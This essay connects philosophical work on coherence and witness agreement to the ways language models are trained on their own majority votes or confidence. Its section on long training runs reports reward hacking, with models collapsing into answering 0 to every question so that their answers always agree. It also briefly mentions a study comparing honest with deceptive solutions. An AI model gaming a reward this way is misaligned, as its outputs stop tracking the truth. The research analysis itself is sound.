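Agreement among a thousand people who had each looked into a matter themselves would be much better evidence than a thousand pages that copy one page's error, which are no better as evidence than the original. Lewis had independent sources in mind when he argued that agreement can make a claim probable. Suppose several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each could have told any of a huge number of false stories, so they would be unlikely to all tell the same one by chance. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lewis wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely".

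A popular method of self-training relies on the same idea. A model answers a question many times, and the training rewards the answers that agree with the majority.

### Whether witnesses need credibility of their own

Lewis, a weak foundationalist, thought that agreement could make reports more credible only if each had a little credibility to begin with. BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even when all of them are habitual liars. Coherence could then justify believing reports that had no initial credibility.

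Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, turned the dispute into a question about probability. Let A be the claim that John committed the robbery, and let E₁ and E₂ be the reports of two witnesses who each accuse him. All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The argument involves three conditions:

- Conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A). Once we know whether John did it, hearing one witness tells us nothing about what the other will say.
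- Nonfoundationalism: P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A). Neither report on its own makes John's guilt any more probable.
- Coherence justification: P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A). The two reports together do make it more probable.

BonJour's position seems to require all three, but the first two rule out the third:

1. By Bayes's theorem, P(A | E₁) = P(A) · P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁). Nonfoundationalism says that the left side equals P(A), so P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁). It follows that P(E₁ | not-A) = P(E₁) too. The witness is equally likely to accuse John whether he is guilty or innocent, and the same goes for the other witness.
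2. By conditional independence, P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) · P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁) · P(E₂). The same calculation for not-A gives the same product.
3. The pair of reports is therefore equally likely whether John is guilty or innocent, so by Bayes's theorem P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

Adding more witnesses of this kind does not change the probability of A. But if each report raises that probability even slightly, and conditional independence holds, two reports raise it more than one does. On these definitions, Lewis was right. His own notion of independence, however, was weaker than the theorem's, and it allows individually useless reports to be useful together.

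### Ten suspects

Suppose John is one of ten equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.2 and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If John is innocent, each witness accuses him with probability 0.8/9, or about 0.089. A single accusation is therefore 2.25 times more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent.

The odds that John is guilty start at 1 to 9, and each independent accusation multiplies them by 2.25. After four accusations they are 25.6 to 9, a probability of 0.74. The table gives the probability of his guilt after one to four witnesses have accused him and nobody has accused anyone else.

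| Witnesses | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 20% of the time, independent | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Right 10% of the time, independent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right 20% of the time, later ones copy the first | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Right 20% of the time, 1% chance that all the later ones copy the first | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Witnesses who pick the right name out of ten only 10% of the time do no better than chance, so their agreement is worthless as evidence however many of them there are. Agreement is also worthless when the other witnesses copy the first, because their reports only repeat what the first one said.

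The last row shows how fragile the benefit is. When witnesses are unreliable, four independent accusations of the same man are so improbable that even a 1% chance of copying becomes a serious rival explanation. The fourth accusation lowers the probability of John's guilt because it makes copying more likely.

### Two ways to save BonJour

Huemer later decided that his refutation had assumed too much. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, his summary of a 2011 paper with the same title, he explains that the independence condition was only meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker condition can do this:

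P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A)

Once one witness has accused John, the other is more likely to accuse him if he is guilty than if he is innocent. This condition is compatible with nonfoundationalism, and the two together imply coherence justification.

For example, suppose one witness tosses a coin to decide whether to accuse John. A second witness has seen the coin and knows whether John is guilty. The second does the same as the first if John is guilty, and the opposite if he is innocent. Neither report alone is evidence about John's guilt, but two accusations prove it, and so do two refusals to accuse him. Huemer shows that combining his weaker condition with nonfoundationalism always has the unwelcome consequence that if neither witness asserts A, that is evidence for A.

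To avoid this, he also replaces nonfoundationalism with a new version, in which a report does not change the probability of A if the other witness does not confirm it: P(A | E₁, not-E₂) = P(A), and likewise with the witnesses swapped. The revised conditions are consistent with one another and no longer make silence count as evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that these conditions are much less standard than the originals. A more serious problem is that they make the first witness's report evidence on its own, as Lewis said it had to be. When someone has heard one accusation and doesn't yet know what the other witness will say, the probability of A will end up above P(A) if the other witness agrees and stay at P(A) if not. The average of the two is above P(A), so the first report has already raised the probability of A.

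Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, does not dispute the theorem but argues that BonJour meant something else by "no credibility". On his reading, a report has no credibility if the claim's probability given the report is 0.5, and negative credibility if that probability is lower. BonJour is then clearly right, as the first row of the table shows, where one accusation leaves John probably innocent but four make him probably guilty.

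Roche also considers a case with ten suspects, where each witness is as likely to be a consistent liar as a consistent truth-teller. One accusation raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9, even though these even odds may seem to express complete ignorance about the witnesses. The accusations are evidence because a liar has nine innocent people to choose from and seldom picks any particular one. To be useless in the theorem's sense, a witness would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

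Olsson objects that such witnesses do have credibility before anyone compares their reports. BonJour's theory was supposed to work without this credibility. Roche answers that a coherentist can accept Olsson's point, because credibility in this sense is not justification. He borrows BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no idea that he is. Norman's belief that the President is in New York is probably true, but a coherentist will say it is unjustified because none of his other beliefs support it.

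This may rescue coherentism as a theory of justification, but it does not help determine whether agreeing labels are true, because the sources still need some connection to the facts. A more radical reply, associated with Thagard and Ted Poston, is that probability theory is the wrong tool for studying coherence. Accepting this reply would also mean giving up the only way we have to calculate how strongly agreement supports a claim.

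### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the very questions that will test it, without their answers. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 64 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
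3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm uses 32 of the responses to make the rewarded ones more probable.
5. The updated model answers again and produces new votes, and the process repeats.

The table shows the percentage of single answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, got right. The first three tests cover mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

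| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1 | 27.7 |

On MATH-500, the model improved almost as much as one trained on the correct answers to the same questions. It also became more accurate than its own original majority votes. On AMC, a smaller model's single answers after training were over 20 percentage points more accurate than its original majority vote. This is possible because the votes improve during training.

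Taking 64 samples from one model is closer to questioning one witness 64 times than to questioning 64 witnesses, and as Huemer notes, a witness who repeats a claim does not add to its justification. The samples are independent once we fix the model and the question, since each is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. But the theorem requires them to be independent once we fix the correct answer. They are not, because a misconception in one sample is evidence that the model has that misconception, which makes it more likely to appear in the next sample too. Extra samples only give a more precise estimate of which answer the model favors.

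Voting helps when the model favors the correct answer but often makes mistakes in reaching it. The gains should therefore depend on how reliable the model already is on each kind of question, and experiments support this. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a smaller model on each. Accuracy rose by 45 points at the easiest level and 17 at the hardest. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tried the method on two models and several kinds of task. Where the models started at 27% and 60%, they gained 28 and 23 points. Where both started below 2%, one gained 0.3 points and the other nothing. These results illustrate the theorem's claim about individual reliability.

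Some of the improvement may not come from better mathematics. In the experiment on difficulty, the untrained model got only 26% of the easiest problems right, a lower share than at the next three levels of difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 after. The model had probably learned, among other things, to stop and give an answer.

### When the most common answer is wrong

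Taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to pick a wrong answer when that answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and scatters its other answers widely. The wrong answer gets more votes than the right one about 65% of the time with 10 samples, about 91% with 64, and over 99% with 256.

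The witnesses in the robbery example avoided this problem because their errors fell evenly on nine people. If 45% of them had disliked James and accused him regardless of what happened, a vote would have convicted him. We can describe this as a failure of reliability, because on this question the witnesses would be more likely to name James than the culprit, or as a failure of independence, because their errors would have a common cause. Both descriptions also fit the model's case.

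Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error in a vote. One is bad luck in sampling, when the vote misses the answer the model favors. The other is that the model favors a wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a sample is right and m the number of samples, an odd number. Then

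P(the vote misses the favored answer) ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With 301 samples, this is at most 0.24% whether the model is right 60% or 40% of the time. The vote is almost certainly right at 60% and almost certainly wrong at 40%, but the votes would look the same, with about 60% for the winner. Wang and colleagues conclude that without outside supervision, there is generally no way to tell that a model favors a wrong answer.

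Training then strengthens the error. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where the updates lead. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, training fully on one round of votes would change it to

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β at 1, one such round raises the wrong answer in the example from 45% to 69% and lowers the right one from 30% to 17%. After three rounds they are at 94% and 3%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, provided that each step raises it and the majority never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, also whether or not the favored answer is correct.

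Surprisingly, then, test-time reinforcement learning worked on AIME 2024, where the vote initially picked the right answer on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which the voted answer is wrong but a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. The model's wrong answers varied so much that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

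That figure is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose two of ten responses give the right answer, three share a wrong answer, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. Those five correctly get a reward of 0, but the two right responses also get 0, and the three that share a wrong answer get 1. Training on this question therefore favors a wrong answer, even though half the rewards are correct.

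Effects on other questions are probably a better explanation. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Two other problems went from wrong to right. The reward in this experiment was the model's confidence rather than a vote, but the result shows that training on wrong answers can strengthen habits that are useful on other problems.

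### Asking different voters

Samples from one model share its misconceptions, so some methods look for more independent voters. Co-Reward also takes votes on a reworded version of each question and rewards answers that win there too. This could expose errors caused by a particular wording, but an answer based on a misconception that doesn't depend on the wording would win both votes. RLCCF polls several models and gives more weight to those whose own answers agree more often, so a model that is consistently wrong would get extra weight.

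Different models can also make the same errors, especially if they learned from much of the same text. The last row of the witness table suggests that if there is even a small chance that all the models got an answer from one bad source, agreement among several weak models is worth far less than if they were independent. The loss would be smaller for more accurate models, because their agreement is more likely to result from their all being right. The theorem requires the models' answers to be independent given the correct answer, and having different developers or names doesn't guarantee that.

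*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which tries to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. According to the survey, such methods make a model less likely to confirm its own errors, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Confidence as a reward

Other methods dispense with voting and reward a model for being confident. The simplest reward is the probability that the model gives to its whole response. Another is low entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

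H = −Σ p log p

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

These rewards amount to asking one witness how sure he is, which helps only if he tends to be surer when he is right. Since there is no second witness, independence is irrelevant, and the results bear only on individual reliability.

He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on a small Qwen model. All five improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short answers, because each added token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total probability of 0.35, and twenty have 0.12. The two rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Accuracy fell most slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, a reward that measures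 how far the next-token probabilities are from being equal.

They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, for 100 passes, using one of the entropy rewards. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was correct. In the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of several methods, on 30 combinations of model and test, also favors voting. Training collapsed before the end in 11 combinations with an entropy reward called RENT, and in three with ordinary majority voting. Their own method, which makes smaller updates when the vote is close, matched or beat the best existing method in 24 combinations. But it only reduces the damage from bad luck in sampling, and does not shrink the update when a wrong answer wins by a large margin.

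### What happens in long runs

The longer a model trains on agreement among its own answers, the less that agreement may depend on the questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using majority votes as the reward. Accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled at its peak, and early in training it rose about as fast as it did with correct answers as the reward. On DAPO, a difficult set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. The reward rose sharply at the moment of collapse because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

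Giving the same answer to every question is an optimal strategy for getting the reward, because the model's responses then always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small model trained on science problems. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also correctly derived the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its other responses also gave 0 as the final answer, so it received the full reward both times.

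Agreement is valuable when reports are individually reliable and independent, and collapse removes both properties. A collapsed model answers 0 to every question whatever the truth is, so its answers have no individual reliability, like the reports of witnesses who draw names from a hat. Its answers also aren't independent in the ordinary sense, because training has taught the model to make them match.

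Better settings seem only to delay the collapse in accuracy. He et al. adjusted the sampling temperature, the number of responses and other settings, then combined the most stable choices. Accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Small datasets are safer. Shafayat and colleagues found no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, after which every response gets the same reward, so the model stops learning. But a small dataset doesn't help if the model settles on wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues trained a weaker model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, its majority answers were nearly always wrong from the start. Agreement among its answers rose to almost 100%, while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

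Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked, which they could detect with correct answers to just 1% of the problems. The second was to take all the votes from the original model before training began. Training was much more stable and about as effective, because the model could no longer change the labels by changing its answers, but any errors in the original votes remained. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse through three passes. This worked even without any correct answers, when they chose the problems on which the original model's most common answer had the largest majority. The size of the majority is a good guide to difficulty when the model's confident answers are usually right, but this method would also select any problem on which the model is confidently wrong.

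## Whether more coherence means more truth

Two witnesses who both accuse John agree completely, but most sets of beliefs or labels fit together only partly. We therefore need a way to measure coherence before we can ask whether the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true. Philosophers have proposed many measures, and designers of self-training methods have chosen several different scores. These often rank the same sets differently.

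### Measures and training scores

Suppose again that there are ten equally likely suspects, and compare three pairs of reports:

- Both witnesses say that John did it.
- Both say that John, Paul or Mary did it.
- One says that John or James did it, and the other says that John or Mary did it.

The simplest measure of coherence is the joint probability, the probability that both reports are true. It is 0.1 for both the first pair and the last, because in each case both reports are true only if John is guilty. But identical reports are surely more coherent than reports that merely overlap.

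Another measure, overlap, divides the probability that both reports are true by the probability that at least one of them is:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

It is 1 whenever two reports say the same thing. For "John or James" and "John or Mary" it is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33.

Tomoji Shogenji proposed a different measure in 1999:

ratio = P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B))

Shogenji's ratio is 1 if neither claim bears on the other, and higher if they support each other. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, describes overlap as measuring how well reports agree and Shogenji's ratio as measuring how striking their agreement is. Witnesses who pick the same man out of ten agree more strikingly than witnesses who name the same three people.

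Training scores are logarithms of similar quantities. The score in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* is the joint log-likelihood, the logarithm of the joint probability. ICM uses mutual predictability, which for two claims is log P(A | B) + log P(B | A). Subtracting the log probability of each claim on its own from the joint log-likelihood gives pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio. Qiu and colleagues made this subtraction when they compared honest solutions with deceptive ones.

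The table gives all six numbers for each pair, with logarithms in base 2. The training scores are for a hypothetical model that gives each suspect a probability of 0.1.

| | "John" twice | "John, Paul or Mary" twice | "John or James", "John or Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Overlap | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Shogenji's ratio | 10 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Joint log-likelihood | −3.3 | −1.7 | −3.3 |
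| Mutual predictability | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Joint log-likelihood is higher for "John, Paul or Mary", because vague claims are more likely to be true, while pointwise mutual information is higher for "John". Mutual predictability gives both the highest possible score. For two claims, it is the sum of the other two training scores (−3.3 + 1.3 = −2 for the last pair), and "John" loses exactly as much in joint log-likelihood as it gains in pointwise mutual information.

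Fitelson's 2003 measure scores how strongly the parts of a set support one another. For two claims, it divides the difference between the probability of B if A is true and the probability of B if A is false by the sum of those two probabilities. "John or Mary" has a probability of 0.5 if "John or James" is true and 0.125 if "John or James" is false, which gives 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. The score is 1 for claims that agree completely and 0 for claims that have no bearing on each other. For larger sets, the measure averages the support between all the different groups of claims, whereas Lewis considered only the support that each claim gets from all the rest.

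Philosophers have not agreed on how to measure coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment in which measures by Douven and Meijs and by Roche matched people's judgments better than the other established measures did.

### A perfect score for an unlikely set

*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) argues against Lewis's definition of congruence with an example that also raises a problem for mutual predictability. In a certain town, all the students like to party, and nobody else does. All the people in their eighties watch birds, and nobody else does. Hardly anyone is both a student and in their eighties. There are four claims about a murder suspect: he is a student, he likes to party, he is in his eighties, and he watches birds.

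Anyone who knows the town can infer each claim from the other three, so the set is congruent. But the half about the student makes the half about the old man very unlikely, and few people would call the story coherent.

Suppose a tenth of the townspeople are students, a twentieth are in their eighties, and one in 10,000 is both. A model that knew these figures would predict each of the four claims with certainty from the others, so labeling all four "True" or all four "False" would get a mutual predictability of 0, the best possible score. But the first labeling has a probability of 0.0001 and the second 0.85. A consistency rule would not distinguish between them, since a student in his eighties is unusual but not impossible.

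Shogenji's ratio also does badly here, since it is 4 for the all-true labeling, which suggests mutual support. Joint log-likelihood detects the clash, scoring the all-true labeling −13.3 and the all-false one −0.2. Real labels seldom predict one another perfectly, but the labels in a large dataset could fall into groups that are internally coherent but fit badly with the other groups. Mutual predictability can miss such a split, which BonJour counted against a system's coherence.

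### The argument from added beliefs

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making beliefs more coherent can make them less likely to be true. They imagined a detective who has strong evidence against a man called Dunnit, but a credible witness reported seeing him two hundred miles away. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but she has one more belief that could be false, so they are less likely to all be true.

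The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simpler example. Jane says Tweety is a bird, and Carl says Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together poorly until Rick says Tweety is a penguin.

To put numbers on this, suppose that 400 of 1,000 animals are birds and 500 cannot fly. Only 20 are flightless birds, and 10 of those are penguins. Shogenji's ratio for Jane's and Carl's claims is 0.02/(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.1. With Rick's claim, it rises to 0.01/(0.4 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 5. The joint probability, meanwhile, falls from 0.02 to 0.01. (Overlap falls as well, as it always does or stays the same when we add a claim. The argument therefore doesn't work against overlap, but many would say that overlap gets this case wrong.)

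Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that Klein and Warfield had calculated the wrong probability. We know that Jane, Carl and Rick have made their reports, and we should take that into account. Suppose that each source is ten times as likely to make its report if it is true as if it is false, and that nothing else influences the report. Of the 1,000 animals, 20 fit both Jane's and Carl's claims, 860 fit exactly one, and 120 fit neither. The probability that both claims are true, given the reports, is

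0.02 / (0.02 + 0.86 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.01) = 0.19

With Rick's report, 10 animals fit all three claims, 10 fit two, 860 fit one and 120 fit none. The probability that all three are true is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.86 × 0.01 + 0.12 × 0.001) = 0.51

The larger set is now more probable as well as more coherent. Rick's report adds a claim that could be false, but the report is also evidence for the other two claims, since every penguin is a flightless bird.

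Bovens and Olsson's reply shows that the question should be whether a measure of coherence is truth-conducive. A measure is truth-conducive if, other things equal, a set of reports with a higher score is more likely to be true, given that the sources have made those reports. The "other things equal" condition has to cover the sources, which must be independent, have some credibility of their own, and be equally reliable in the sets we compare. They must also be fallible, as Olsson points out, because we can believe a perfectly reliable source without checking whether its reports cohere.

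### Two impossibility theorems

Even under these conditions, no useful measure of coherence is truth-conducive in general. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first proof in a 2003 book. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann 2006) gives an example with two sets of three claims. The table shows the probability, before any reports, that a given number of the claims are false.

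| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Set T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Let x be the probability that a source makes its report if it is false, divided by the probability that it makes the report if it is true. In the penguin example, x was 0.1. As in that example, the probability that all three claims are true, given the reports, is

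a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

where a₀ to a₃ are the numbers in the table. Bovens and Hartmann define a source's reliability as 1 − x. At a reliability of 0.9, set T is more likely to be true, by 0.65 to 0.61. At 0.5, set S is, by 0.17 to 0.15.

Set T leaves less room for a single mistake, which is the main danger when sources are good, but a lot of room for two mistakes, which poor sources can easily make.

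Measures of coherence depend only on the probabilities of the claims, not on how reliable the sources are. But the correct ranking of sets S and T changes with reliability. T should rank above S at a reliability of 0.9 and below it at 0.5, so any measure that ranks one set above the other is wrong in one of these cases. Both sets start with the same joint probability, so a difference in that probability can't explain the reversal.

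Olsson objects that a measure could avoid the problem by giving both sets the same score. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that we should stop expecting to rank every set, because some sets may not be comparable in coherence. They also show that the existing measures work for pairs of claims if we hold the joint probability and the reliability fixed.

Olsson's own theorem uses an even simpler case, in which two independent witnesses affirm the same claim. Let h be the probability of the claim beforehand. Each witness is reliable with probability r and then affirms the claim only if it is true. An unreliable witness affirms it with probability h whether it is true or not. A witness therefore affirms a true claim with probability r + (1 − r)h and a false one with probability (1 − r)h. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the claim after both have affirmed it is

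(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

The table gives this probability for several values of h and r.

| Probability beforehand | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The 0.1 column is for two witnesses who both say "John", and the 0.3 column is for two who both say "John, Paul or Mary". If each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable, the vaguer claim ends up slightly more probable. At 60%, the more specific claim does. Shogenji's ratio always ranks agreement on "John" higher, which is wrong at 20%, while joint probability always ranks it lower, which is wrong at 60%.

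When a claim's starting probability h is lower, the claim needs more support, but agreement on it also gives more support, because unreliable witnesses would rarely both affirm it by chance. Which effect is larger depends on r. The final probability is lowest when h is r/(1 + r), which is 0.17 when r is 0.2 and 0.375 when r is 0.6.

The proof relies on the fact that this low point moves from 0 toward ½ as r rises from 0 to 1. Suppose two claims both have starting probabilities below ½, and a measure gives agreement on one a different score from agreement on the other.

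1. If it gives the less probable claim the higher score, choose r small enough to put the low point below both starting probabilities. From there on, the final probability rises with h, so the claim with the higher score is less likely to be true.
2. If it gives the more probable claim the higher score, choose r large enough to put the low point above both. Up to there, the final probability falls as h rises, so the claim with the higher score is again less likely to be true.

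A truth-conducive measure must therefore give all these cases the same score, and Olsson extends the argument to claims with starting probabilities of ½ or more. Overlap and mutual predictability both meet this requirement, since when two witnesses say the same thing, overlap is always 1 and mutual predictability is always 0. But this means that each measure gives the same score whether agreement leaves a claim with a probability of 0.58 or 0.87.

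Overlap fails in other cases too. Olsson's 2002 paper compares two groups of witnesses to the roll of a die. In one group, two people say it came up one. In the other, 99 people say so, and one more says it was a one or a two. The small group has the higher overlap (1 against 0.5), but the large group gives us far better reason to believe it was a one.

Lewis hoped we would not need to know how reliable our sources are. He wrote that the initial credibility of memories "does not need to be assigned" as long as it is above zero. In Olsson's model, he is right that enough independent witnesses will make almost any claim nearly certain, but the number needed depends on r. For a claim that starts at 0.1, two agreeing witnesses bring the probability above 0.95 if r is 0.6, but it takes 13 if r is 0.05. A coherence score alone therefore can't show how probable a claim is. Huemer (2006), reviewing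 Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, reports the same conclusion, that a high degree of coherence cannot secure a high probability of truth.

### Replies to the theorems

The theorems show that every informative measure sometimes ranks sets in the wrong order, but they don't show how often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Staffan Angere used computer simulations to find out. For almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, though some measures did better than others. Coherence would then be a fallible sign of truth.

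This is less reassuring for self-training. If a few false labelings score higher than the true one, a search for the highest score is much more likely to select one of them than a random comparison is to include one.

Some philosophers think coherence is better evidence about the sources than about the claims. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that, in a standard case, higher coherence by some measures raises the probability that the sources are reliable. In Olsson's model with r at 0.2, agreement on "John" raises the probability that a given witness is reliable to 0.41, but agreement on "John, Paul or Mary" raises it only to 0.27. Here Shogenji's ratio gives the right order whatever r is, but Schubert later proved that no measure gives the right order in every case.

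Others object to what the theorems hold fixed. In *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, Schupbach (2007) argues that Bovens and Hartmann's conditions are not clearly the right ones and that other plausible conditions avoid their result. Olsson's theorem is open to a similar objection because he compares claims with different starting probabilities. He defends the comparison by arguing that starting probability is too closely tied to coherence to count as one of the "other things" that must be held equal.

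Adding conditions can also make the question trivial. Shogenji suggested comparing only sets whose individual probabilities have the same product. His measure of coherence is the joint probability divided by that product, so among such sets a more coherent one always has a higher joint probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that this defense risks making coherence truth-conducive by definition.

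In self-training, the search compares labelings of a single dataset using one model's probabilities. If those probabilities were right, the labeling with the highest joint log-likelihood would be the one most likely to be entirely correct, and neither theorem rules this out. But the score doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Mutual predictability wouldn't guarantee the most probable labeling even if they were, since it gave the same perfect score to labelings with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.0001.

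Labels from a search are also much less independent than the witnesses in the theorems, because the search chooses each label to fit the others. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Once a search has fitted labels to one another, their truth is no longer needed to explain why they fit. Any evidence for the labels has to come from the model's probabilities and from how many examples could be fitted together easily.

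Lydia McGrew suggests asking how well reports jointly support some hypothesis, rather than how well they cohere with each other. The hypothesis need not be that all the reports are true. If the reports together support it and each contributes to that support, they are evidence for it. For a model's labels, the hypothesis might be that the model is judging whether solutions are correct. But a rival hypothesis, such as that the model is judging what a typical reader would believe, may predict equally coherent labels. To decide between them, we would need examples on which they predict different labels, and the correct labels for those examples.

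The least controversial use of coherence is to detect false beliefs. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, however reliable their sources are. Olsson rejects coherence as a guide to truth, but he accepts this point and regards incoherence as a good reason to consider revising our beliefs. Incoherence doesn't show which belief to give up.

### What probabilistic coherence guarantees

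The same limitation applies to degrees of belief, although coherence does come with a guarantee in this case. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. His theorem extends a result that Bruno de Finetti proved for inaccuracy measured by squared distance.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to rain tomorrow and 0.4 to no rain. These add up to 1.2, so they are incoherent. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the squared distance from the truth for these forecasts and two others. A lower distance is better.

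| Rain, no rain | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 (incoherent) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Drawing the forecasts as points on a plane shows why this works. The coherent ones lie on the straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both ends.

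Only some of the points on the line have this advantage. The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 and of 0.2 and 0.8 are both coherent, but if it rains, the first does worse than the original and the second does much worse. The theorem therefore gives an incoherent forecaster a reason to move to particular coherent credences, but it doesn't imply that coherent forecasters are more accurate than incoherent ones. The guaranteed gain can also be small, and here it is 0.02.

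The theorem doesn't support ICM's repairs, because ICM uses only definite labels. If it has labeled both a claim and its opposite "True", one label is correct and the other is incorrect, so the squared distance from the truth is 1. Giving each claim a probability of 0.5 would reduce this to 0.5, whichever claim is true. ICM instead changes one of the labels. The distance falls to 0 if it changes the incorrect label and rises to 2 if it changes the correct one, so whether the repair helps on average depends on how well the model chooses which label to change.

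### Consistency checks on forecasts

Forecasting is a natural place to use incoherence as a warning sign of error, because the correct answers aren't known in advance. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that forecast more consistently also forecast more accurately.

They wrote ten checks based on the laws of probability. The simplest requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another requires differently worded versions of a question to get the same answer. A check on conditional probabilities, called Cond, requires that

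P(A) · P(B | A) = P(A and B)

Paleka and colleagues mainly measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and they count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. In a market that pays traders according to the logarithm of the probabilities they set, forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.01. The two forecasts should add up to 1, and these are off by 0.1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are off by the same amount but allow more than five times the profit, because errors near 0 and 1 are more serious.

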